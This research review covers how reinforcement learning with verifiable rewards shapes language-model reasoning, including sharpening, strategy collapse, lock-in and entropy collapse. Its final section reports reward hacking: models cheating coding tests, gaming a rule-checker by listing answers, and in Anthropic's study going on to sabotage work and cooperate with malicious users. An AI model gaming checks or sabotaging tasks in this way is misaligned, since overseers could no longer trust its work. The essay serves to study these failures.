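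Researchers disagree about whether RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent (sharpening) or also finds new ones (discovery). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It compares models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, giving each model up to about 1,024 attempts per problem.

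The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. In another run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily declined.

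Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each problem in 2% of attempts, and that RL raises the success rate to 60% on seven in ten problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the rest.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 2% | 42% |
| Pass@256 | 99.4% | 70.8% |

The trained model is much more useful, but it has almost lost three problems in ten.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guessing could explain the base model's successes. This is a particular concern on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. They read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for five of the six clear cases. Six RL algorithms gave similar pass@k results, and making the RL model's output as varied as the base model's did not close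 the gap. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, however, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

They conclude that the base model's abilities set an upper limit on what current RLVR can achieve. The crossover shows that RL made success rarer on some problems, but it doesn't by itself establish this limit, because the trained model may use some approaches that the base model lacked.

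A general method that appears once in 100,000 attempts before RL would raise pass@1,024 by at most about one percentage point, which is hard to detect on a small benchmark. But Yue and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts per training step in their comparison of algorithms. At that rate, the method would appear about ten times in a run of 1,000 steps, even if its probability never rose. RL could therefore find and amplify a method that tests of the base model had missed.

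Two other results have similar limits. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the RL model solved, but the two models may have solved them in different ways. Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a response. For two AIME problems, the RL model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model was likely to produce similar text. But perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can be low even when one essential token is very unlikely. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token with a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

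A language model gives every possible response some probability, so calling a response "absent" can only mean that it is too rare to find. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. The practical question is how rare a solution can be before RL fails to find it.

### Why some problems get worse

The gating claim explains why RL fails to improve problems that the model never solves, but it doesn't explain why problems that the model could sometimes solve get worse. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trace the loss to interference between problems. After an update on response y to problem x, the log-probability of a response y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

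η · K · A

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage of y, and K measures how much the gradients for y and y′ point in the same direction. If K is negative, rewarding y makes y′ less likely, even if y′ is correct.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Meanwhile, correct solutions that the base model had written for other problems became less likely. The more their probability fell between two checkpoints, the more pass@128 tended to fall.

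Most successes come from problems that the model already solves often, so these problems have the most influence on the shared parameters. A harder problem can then lose its few successes and stop contributing any training signal. This is the relative-gain claim applied to problems instead of routes. To counter this, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems with low success rates and penalised the loss of earlier behaviour, which improved pass@k across their benchmarks.

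### Evidence for discovery

Liu and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that RL can discover new reasoning, blamed the shrinking coverage partly on training runs that were too short. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe the discovery view in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* as the claim that RLVR can find reasoning patterns that the model did not learn in pretraining and does not produce under repeated sampling. A strong example is the Manufactoria experiment by Sun and colleagues, where the model failed every test problem in all 128 attempts before training and solved nearly all of the problems afterward. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL can also combine existing skills into new ones. Such combinations can be extremely rare even when the individual skills are common.

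Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that sharpening comes from fine-tuning before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints along the way. At a checkpoint only 4 billion tokens into pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. RL applied directly to the pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

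For the earliest checkpoints, some random seeds gave no improvement, and the companion post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), reports the best of four seeds for them. It also compares five rollouts per problem with 64 on problems that the model rarely solved. Training with 64 rollouts needed fewer problems to reach a given accuracy, but both settings ended at similar accuracy.

Fine-tuning can't fully explain sharpening. Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and those models still lost coverage. The small models in *Echo Chamber* also lost coverage, although their pretraining data included worked solutions. Commercial base models may have had similar data, which would make the distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning less clear. Bansal and colleagues tested only up to 32 attempts, while the crossovers Yue and colleagues found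 often took more attempts to appear.

A rise in pass@32 also doesn't prove that the model discovered a new way to solve a problem. If RL raises a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 3% to 81%, even if the model solves the problem the same way as before.

### Looking at the probabilities directly

Chess allows a more direct test, because a researcher can list every legal move and calculate how likely the model is to choose each one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of play that served as written reasoning, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

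Shen and colleagues used puzzles that the model had not trained on to compare the probability of each move before and after RL. They estimated each probability by averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. Two other changes were more common on harder puzzles. Sometimes a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the model's top three. In other cases, the correct move stayed outside the top three and the wrong move that the model already preferred became more likely.

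RL makes unlikely correct moves more likely, so it can do more than strengthen the model's first choice. But a move with a probability of 4% would already appear in at least one of 16 attempts 48% of the time, while a solution that needs three such moves in a row would appear in only about one in 16,000 attempts. Shen and colleagues' 5% threshold covers both cases, so their result is better evidence that RL amplifies rare routes than that it creates new ones.

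The growth of wrong moves fits with interference. These puzzles weren't in the training set, so updates on other puzzles must have made the wrong moves more likely. A habit that wins easy games can spread to positions where it fails. These gains and losses could cancel out in pass@k, and Shen and colleagues found that, for all but the smallest models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL while pass@1 rose.

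Models that predicted human games more accurately after pretraining consistently performed better after a given amount of RL. General-purpose models without this pretraining did much worse in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), where RL on Qwen and Llama models plateaued on chess puzzles. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of reasoning from a stronger model did not raise the plateau. The suspected cause is a lack of chess knowledge rather than poor reasoning.

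### Learning from successes and from failures

Each RL update makes successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely, and these two effects move the policy in different directions. Tang and colleagues separated them by training three models on successes only, on failures only, or on both.

Training on successes alone quickly reduced the policy's entropy and shortened its responses, while training on failures alone kept entropy higher and made responses longer. Tang and colleagues also counted short token sequences in the rollouts. Models trained on successes reused more sequences from earlier correct answers, while those trained on failures produced more sequences that had not appeared before.

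A new sequence of tokens isn't necessarily a new idea. One model trained only on failures ended up writing garbled text, which would also score highly on novelty. The same model, trained only on successes, learned to guess answers without working through the problem. Training on both kinds of rollout worked better than training on either alone. In a test of different weights, giving successes half as much weight as failures produced the best results on validation problems.

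The narrowing in *Echo Chamber* and the crossovers in pass@k may therefore depend on how strongly an algorithm rewards success relative to how strongly it punishes failure. Tang and colleagues applied this idea in a method that gives extra weight, early in training, to unlikely tokens in successful rollouts and to likely tokens in failed ones. The extra weight then fades, because keeping it too long made training unstable.

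### When one strategy drives out the others

Narrowing can eventually reduce accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study runs in which accuracy improves for a long time and then falls abruptly. They saw this in Qwen and Phi models with several RL algorithms, and attribute it to how strategies interact.

They define a strategy as a group of rollouts that respond to updates in the same way. For any two rollouts on a problem, they multiply the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as in Nguyen and colleagues' K. A positive product means rewarding one rollout also makes the other more likely. On MATH-500, the product was usually strongly positive for correct solutions that used the same method, but small or negative for those that used different methods, so rewarding one correct method could make another less likely.

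Reinforcement learning can put specialised methods at a disadvantage. Suppose a general method solves 95 problems in a batch and a specialised one solves the other five. Each success with the specialised method raises its log-probability by one unit, and each success with the general method lowers the specialised method's log-probability by 0.1. The increases total 5 units and the decreases total 9.5, so the specialised method becomes less likely by 4.5 units, although it is correct every time the model uses it. The model then uses it less often in later batches, so its successes raise its log-probability even less.

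Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about step size and response length, GRPO and two related algorithms are very likely to concentrate almost all of the probability for a problem on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to achieve high accuracy on a varied set of problems. They argue that training eventually reduces the number of usable strategies below this minimum, and accuracy collapses.

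Concentration isn't always harmful. In *Echo Chamber*, the shift to a single format usually came with the largest gain in accuracy, presumably because one format can express solutions to many kinds of problem. The proof about the minimum number of strategies requires problems with many possible answers, so it doesn't apply to GPQA, a science test with four choices per question. Huang and colleagues note that concentration need not cause a collapse there.

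A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent concentration. In the formula from Tomihari's analysis, the penalty preserves the starting ratio between two strategies only if they earn equal rewards. With λ = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the ratio by about 7, and a difference of 0.5 by about 150. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this, and several of their runs with penalties still collapsed.

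Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, a stronger model suggests four methods for each problem without solving it. The model being trained makes separate attempts with each method, and a penalty applies if correct solutions by one method gain probability faster than those by the others. The penalty depends only on differences between the methods, so all four can improve together. At test time, the model has to come up with its own method.

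Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% for the best of the other algorithms. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about four problems. The gains were smaller but consistent on other benchmarks, including 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 4.2 points on a coding test. With 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 32.6 percentage points more of the 2026 AIME with Mesh Learning than with any of the other algorithms.

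The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, and some models did worse with them. The model had also seen several methods for every problem in those runs, but without the penalty, nothing stopped it from increasingly favoring one method.

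## Whether the first route stays dominant

A route that wins early can still dominate at the end of training without being locked in, because a better route may be gaining on it too slowly to notice. Alternatively, the policy may have stopped trying the better route, although the model could still carry it out, or the network may have become worse at learning. All three problems can produce the same flat reward curve, but longer training alone reliably fixes only the first.

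### How long a better route takes to win

The two-route formula gives the length of the delay. When failures are rare, the log-odds of the better route move at 2 · d · p(1 − p), where p is its probability and d is the difference in reward. The probability itself changes at p(1 − p) times that speed, so

dp/dt = 2d · p²(1 − p)²

Integrating from a starting probability p₀ to one half gives the time the better route needs to draw level:

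T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / 2d

For a rare route, the first term is by far the largest, so a route that starts ten times rarer needs almost ten times as long. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds move at a constant speed d, and the time is only ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/d. With a reward difference of 0.2, the times are:

| Starting share of the better route | Plain softmax gradient | Replicator equation |
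|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 11 |
| 1% | 270 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,530 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 46 |

One unit of time is one step of size 1, so the third row would take about 25,000 steps at a step size of 0.1.

The better route stays rare for most of that wait. Starting from 0.1% of rollouts, it takes about 2,260 of the 2,530 units to reach 1%, and the average reward rises by less than 0.002 in that time. It then grows from 1% to half of all rollouts in 270 units. A researcher who stopped the run after 2,000 units would find the better route at about 0.5% and could easily conclude that the policy had locked into the first route.

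In theory, then, continued pressure favours the better route. The experiment with yearly cutoffs fits this, since a policy that produced at most 19% of responses rose to 96% once the reward favoured it. But 19% is a large share, and a real run may never sample a much rarer route. If a run makes 16 attempts at a problem in each of 50 passes through the data, a route with a probability of 0.1% has a 45% chance of never appearing. A single appearance also gives little information about which route is better. If the better route always succeeds and the worse one succeeds 80% of the time, both usually earn a reward of 1.

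Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often an update changes the policy without including a given rare route. If μ is the policy's total success rate, τ is the probability of the rare correct route and N is the group size, the answer is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the group misses the rare route. The other two remove the groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail. For a policy that succeeds half the time and uses the rare route in 1% of rollouts, the result is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare route. Groups of 8 usually produce an update but miss the rare route, and the update can shift probability from that route to the successful routes that the group did sample.

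Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Average pass@256 on mathematics was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32, while pass@1 rose from 36.2% to 39.2%.

### Solutions that the model no longer starts

A model may stop using a route and still be able to carry it out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tests for this by sorting solutions into families according to how they open. Between steps 50 and 275 of a PPO run, the model's openings became concentrated in fewer families. But when the researchers supplied the opening, the model's completion rate was on average 10.7 percentage points higher at step 275 than at step 50, across the same problems and openings.

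In 28 cases, the model had used a family at step 50 but never opened with it in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, it still completed the intended kind of solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at step 50. The model could therefore still produce these solutions but rarely or never started them on its own. Some of the openings may still have had a small probability, since an opening used 1% of the time has a 4% chance of not appearing in 320 attempts. Reward could make such a family common again only after the model opened with it.

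Another way to test for lock-in is to give an early and a late checkpoint the same further training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) comes close to this. The researchers first trained a model with rewards based on its own confidence instead of on tests. By step 105, the model's entropy had collapsed, and in two of the three versions its reasoning had shrunk to about four tokens. They then ran 40 steps of ordinary GRPO from steps 50 and 105 of each version. In two versions, the run from step 105 almost caught up with the run from step 50, reaching an accuracy of 0.142 against 0.146 and 0.148 against 0.151. In the third, where the collapse was most severe, the run from step 105 reached 0.139 and then fell to 0.129, while the run from step 50 peaked at 0.143.

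So a badly narrowed policy can recover much of its accuracy within a few dozen steps, though these figures don't show whether the lost routes came back.

*WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to find the right place to click on a screen, describes a model that had too much supervised fine-tuning before RL and did not recover with extra GRPO steps. The researchers call its policy "locked" but attribute the problem to the fine-tuning, not to RL, which makes this a case of prior dependence.

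Early gains can also disappear. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks which problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. With RLVR, the model solved some problems it had previously failed, but later in training it failed some of them again. Chance could explain some of these gains and losses, because a model with a 0.4% success rate on a problem has a 36% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

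### Runs that differ only by chance

The sharpest split between otherwise identical runs appears in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026), which trained a small network to solve equations one step at a time and rewarded each step that made the equation simpler. The 10,000 training equations included four classes that require a change of variables, such as quadratics. Five runs differed only in the random seed. Three learned the task to some degree, with test accuracies between 27% and 83%, while the other two stalled at 10% or less.

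The stalled runs had learned to solve some equations, but at least 85% of those they solved in training came from the easiest class, and almost none from the classes that need a change of variables. In the successful runs, each of those four classes supplied 20–25% of the solved equations. O'Keeffe also looked for dormant neurons, units that have almost stopped responding and are a common sign that a network has lost its ability to learn. Neither the stalled nor the successful runs had any.

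This looks like early lock-in, and the training method may have encouraged it. The algorithm stored successful solutions and mixed them back into later training, although it regularly discarded the oldest ones. But the runs ended after five million steps, so the policies that stalled might just have been learning slowly. The classes are also separate tasks rather than rival routes to the same reward, so the split resembles the interference between problems that Nguyen and colleagues described.

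As a remedy, O'Keeffe tried a curriculum that favours the classes on which the policy is improving fastest or has practised least. Six of eight runs then succeeded, compared with three of five before. A difference that small could easily be chance, and O'Keeffe estimates that a reliable comparison would need at least 20 runs of each kind.

Few RLVR studies come near that number. Those that repeat a run from the same checkpoint typically use three seeds and report benchmark scores, which vary little between runs. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs with different task orders and rollouts ended with success rates of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% on mathematics benchmarks. Three runs in *WinDOM*, which also trained on different samples of the prompts, differed by at most 0.9 points.

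Similar scores are weak evidence against path dependence, because two routes that earn the same reward can produce the same score. Three ordinary GRPO runs in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), for example, had similar pass@1 on AIME problems, from 7.6% to 8.7%, but their pass@256 varied more widely, from 43.3% to 47.8%.

In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of whether a model's reasoning is faithful to its actions, three runs with the same reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of behavioural dependence, so the direction of the effect depended on the seed. The spread between these runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards the study compared.

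Three seeds can also miss an uncommon outcome. If one run in five ends on an unusual route, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will, and about a 4% chance that none of 14 will.

### When an old goal blocks a new one

The order of training can matter as well as luck. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and others trained on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

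Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more strongly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the stages could therefore change what the agent valued. Brown and Young did not find strong order effects when the goals shared no feature.

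They explain this with a model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their total reaches a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 2 and that every feature starts at 0 and is equally easy to learn. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 1 each. A red cross then already has a value of 1, so the second stage adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross.

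| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the goals are a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 1 in either order.

In this model, an old preference blocks a new one because acting on the old one already yields most of the reward. Valuing red was never a mistake in the second stage, so this isn't lock-in in the strong sense.

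The order of training also had a small effect compared with training history in general. Brown and Young's model predicted an agent's preferences from its training with an average error of 0.151 (KL divergence). A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, while one that ignored the first stage had an error of 0.204. Page's strict definition of path dependence requires order to matter, so most of the influence of earlier training here would not count as path dependence.

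Each agent had only one random seed, so the experiment doesn't measure the role of chance. Brown and Young also changed the goal between stages, whereas a single RLVR run normally keeps the same reward throughout.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

In 2022 Nikishin and colleagues, who trained agents on games and control problems, described a primacy bias, in which a network fits its earliest experiences so closely that it learns less from later ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that many RL algorithms train on repeatedly. Early experiences spend longer in the buffer, so the algorithm uses them more often.

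Suppose an agent adds one experience to the buffer at every step, never deletes any, and trains on one stored experience chosen at random. After 100,000 steps, it will have trained on the experience from step 100 about 6.9 times on average, but only about 0.7 times on the one from step 50,000.

Nikishin and colleagues addressed this problem by periodically resetting the last layers of the network while keeping the replay buffer. The agent loses part of what it has learned, but it can relearn from more experience than it had the first time. A later method, Reset Deep Ensembles, maintains several networks and resets one at a time.

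*AltNet* (2025) treats the primacy bias as one form of plasticity loss, a gradual decline in a network's ability to adapt. Other researchers have linked this decline to dead units, growing weights and less varied internal features, but the exact cause is still unknown, according to *AltNet*.

This mechanism should be weaker in standard RLVR because GRPO normally discards its rollouts after one or a few updates, so early rollouts do not accumulate in a buffer. Heavy reuse of data could bring the problem back. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) tested resets with DPO, a method that trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Resets improved results on GSM8K and MATH when training reused the same data several times, although at ten reuses performance declined even with resets. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) applies the concept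 to RLVR itself.

Neither O'Keeffe's stalled runs nor the unused solution families in *Locked at the Entrance* showed signs of this kind of damage. The policy's choice of what to try more likely explains both.

### What a nearly straight path shows

RLVR changes a model's weights in a surprisingly regular way, which might suggest that a run's outcome is settled early. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL. In each weight matrix, they kept only the strongest direction of change and scaled it up to match the size of the full change. The resulting models kept, on average, about 99% of the RL-trained models' reasoning performance.

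As training progressed, the simplified changes and the model's accuracy followed a nearly straight-line relationship, with an average R² of 0.914 (1 would be a perfect fit). Supervised fine-tuning and distillation showed neither pattern. Cai and colleagues then used early checkpoints to predict the end of training. For Qwen3-8B, the average scores across six benchmarks were:

| Algorithm | After 10% of training | Predicted from first 10% | After 40% of training | Predicted from first 40% | After full training |
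|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.6 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 43.4 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.9 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The prediction from the first 10% of training recovered between a third and a half of the remaining improvement. The prediction from the first 40% recovered almost all of the remaining improvement for DAPO, two thirds for GRPO and about half for RLOO. The method also sets its target as a fraction of the fully trained model's accuracy, which a developer would have to guess before finishing the run.

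These results are good evidence of a smooth path but not of early commitment. Two runs from the same checkpoint could follow straight lines in different directions, one towards recursion and the other towards loops. Or every run could go in the same direction because the starting checkpoint had already determined it. Comparing directions across seeds would distinguish these possibilities. To test for commitment, researchers could change the reward partway through training and see how quickly the direction changed. The predictions also concern accuracy, which doesn't establish which route a run took, because two routes can be equally accurate.

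A straight-line forecast can even miss a takeover. In the earlier example, the better route starts at 0.1% and catches up after about 2,530 units. If we assume its log-odds keep rising at their initial rate, we would expect it to take about 17,000 units, nearly seven times as long.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fits straight lines against the number of training steps, so it doesn't need accuracy scores. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to predict the model's outputs as well as its weights. Output predictions would be more useful than weight predictions for studying lock-in, because next-token probabilities can show which route a model is likely to take.

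### Entropy collapse

RLVR often sharply reduces a policy's entropy early in training, a drop researchers call entropy collapse. In *EEPO* (2025), the entropy of Qwen2.5-3B fell within the first few GRPO steps, even with a bonus for keeping it high. Accuracy continued to rise on test problems like those in training but declined on AMC 2023, a separate mathematics competition.

The researchers hypothesize that relative gain causes the collapse, as the policy's dominant way of solving a problem crowds out the others and leaves fewer chances to find a better one.

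Low entropy alone doesn't show that a policy has locked in. Entropy is 0.69 nats when two routes are equally likely and 0.06 nats when they are split 99 to 1, whether the favoured route is the better or the worse one. Entropy also falls when a model becomes more certain of its wording while still using several methods.

Adding randomness, through a higher sampling temperature or an entropy bonus, usually leaves the dominant route the most likely, because both methods flatten the whole distribution. It can also harm training. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with an entropy bonus collapsed sooner than training with plain GRPO, and that the bonus made irrelevant words such as "cost" more likely in mathematical reasoning.

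### Methods that keep rare routes alive

More selective methods change which problems count most, which correct answers earn most, or what the policy samples. F-GRPO, the method that Plyusov and colleagues propose, gives less weight to problems that the model already solves often. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the share of the group's rollouts that succeeded and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven successes out of eight keeps 35% of its weight, and a group with one success keeps 94%. Across nine combinations of models and algorithms, pass@256 on mathematics rose by an average of 3.9 points, and pass@1 stayed the same or improved.

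F-GRPO raised pass@256 on Qwen2.5-7B to 70.3%, from 64.1% with plain GRPO. The model scored 70.5% before RL, so F-GRPO mostly prevented a loss. Plain GRPO reached 69.2% in a control run with a lower learning rate, chosen to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates. Smaller updates could therefore account for most of the gain in that test.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts much more weight than GRPO on problems with few successes. It computes advantages as GRPO does, but divides by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation. With enough rollouts, this approaches maximising the logarithm of the success rate, so going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. One success in a group of 64 gets an advantage of 63, versus about 7.9 under GRPO.

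One test of the method used ImageNet, where a network sorts images into 1,000 categories and an untrained one is right about once in a thousand guesses. The network learned steadily with the method but made little progress with a plain policy gradient, even with 1,024 guesses per image. On reasoning tasks, models trained with the method needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time than models trained with GRPO.

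Neither rule gives more weight to a rare route than to a common one on the same problem, because all successes in a group still get the same advantage. A very large update from a lone success could even make the leading route depend more on luck.

An algorithm has to distinguish among correct answers to protect the rare route itself. *Rewarding the Unlikely*, a 2025 paper by He, Fried and Welleck, proposes extra reward for correct answers that the policy considers improbable. When Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, the model scored 37.1% on pass@1 and 69.1% on pass@256, slightly lower on both than with F-GRPO.

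Cue-GRPO, the method in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, moves credit from repeated correct solutions towards rarer ones. With each of three seeds, it raised pass@256 on the AIME over ordinary GRPO, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. But the ordinary GRPO runs differed from one another by up to 4.5 points, so comparing single runs with different seeds could have been misleading.

All of these rules can act only on routes that appear in the group. *EEPO* changes the sampling instead, with a method called sample-then-forget:

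1. The policy produces half of the rollouts for a problem.
2. If entropy has fallen below a threshold, the algorithm takes one step on a temporary copy of the model to make those responses less likely.
3. The altered copy produces the other half.
4. GRPO updates the real policy using both halves, and the algorithm discards the copy.

On Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy across four benchmarks was 26.1%, compared with 21.0% for GRPO and 23.9% for GRPO with a stronger entropy bonus. Most of the gain over GRPO came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The average also rose on the two other models, by 33.0% and 10.4% relative to GRPO.

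Huang, Xu and colleagues found that GRPO gradually removes unlikely words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Their method, Lp-Reg, adds a penalty when training is about to push such a word's probability towards zero. The penalty applies only if the word is among the least likely in the batch, appeared in a response with a negative advantage and had at least 2% of the probability of the most likely word at that point. The last condition is meant to exclude noise.

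With this protection, Qwen3-14B averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, an improvement of 2.66% over earlier methods. A 32-billion-parameter model also trained stably for about 3,000 steps. But if the most likely word has a probability of 90%, the noise filter excludes every word below 1.8%, so a route that begins with a rarer word gets no protection.

Higher accuracy or pass@k doesn't prove that a method has preserved different routes. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counts the distinct approaches in a model's solutions, not differences in wording. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of several RLVR methods, including some designed to preserve diversity. Every method left the model with fewer approaches than it had before RL, and none of the diversity methods did significantly better than ordinary GRPO. The number of approaches kept falling in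 longer runs.

Plyusov and colleagues report a more favourable result for F-GRPO. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the variety of mathematical strategies on four benchmarks, and F-GRPO scored higher than GRPO on all four. The two studies used different models and measures of variety, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

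## When the first success is an unintended one

On some tasks cheating is easier than solving the problem, so the first rewarded attempt will probably be a cheat. Suppose a coding model solves a hard task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and passes the tests by cheating once in 1,000. The first success will be a cheat in about 91% of runs. If the task is faulty, for example because a test expects the wrong output, no honest attempt can pass, so every success is a cheat, however rare cheating is.

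GRPO also reinforces these hacks strongly. A lone hack in a group of 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.9, while each success on a problem that the model solves in 5 of 16 attempts gets 1.5. The usual filter, which keeps tasks of medium difficulty, gives only partial protection. It drops an impossible task that the model always fails, but if the model cheats in half its attempts, the same task appears to have the ideal difficulty.

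*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes an RLVR task in which models had to work out a general rule from examples, such as which trains travel east. After training, the models stopped looking for rules and listed the answer for each train separately. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the answers matched.

### The boat that went in circles

The best-known case of reward hacking is much older. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an RL agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

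Some alignment researchers have since used the boat to illustrate lock-in. On their account, the boat circled once by accident, scored points and therefore circled more often. The circling kept it from reaching the finish line regularly, so it had little chance to learn to race.

The boat is a poor example of lock-in because circling earned more than any normal finish could. Under the concentration result, an agent that had first learned to race would still have switched to circling once it sampled the loop often enough. Google DeepMind (2020) describes circling as the optimal policy under that reward. The agent still had to come across the lagoon before it could learn to stay there, so gating applies.

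The targets were a form of partial credit, like rewards for passing some of the tests in a coding task. Google DeepMind notes that such extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". With a potential-based reward, every position has a value, and the agent receives the change in value when it moves. If the boat gained 10 points for each marker it passed and lost 10 for going back past one, it would earn nothing for a full circle.

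The boat would show lock-in only if finishing earned more reward than circling. An agent that circled in nearly every attempt might then take a very long time to discover this. But if it sometimes circled once and went on to win, training would reinforce the attempts that spent less time circling, because they leave more time for the race. An early habit is therefore most likely to last when it prevents the better outcome altogether.

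### From fooling tests to wider misbehaviour

A language model may be able to cheat without being inclined to. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited the task in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low rate without prompting is related to how slowly it learned to hack during RL. Training prompts rarely ask a model to cheat, so the time until the first hack depends on the unprompted rate.

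Anthropic deliberately shortened that wait in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In one version, the prompt described ways to cheat. In the other, the researchers first trained the model on invented articles and papers about these hacks, a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning. The model then practised on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the hacks worked.

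The models that learned to hack also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broader bad behaviour. The documents alone did not have this effect in Anthropic's study, which suggests that the hacking during RL was responsible.

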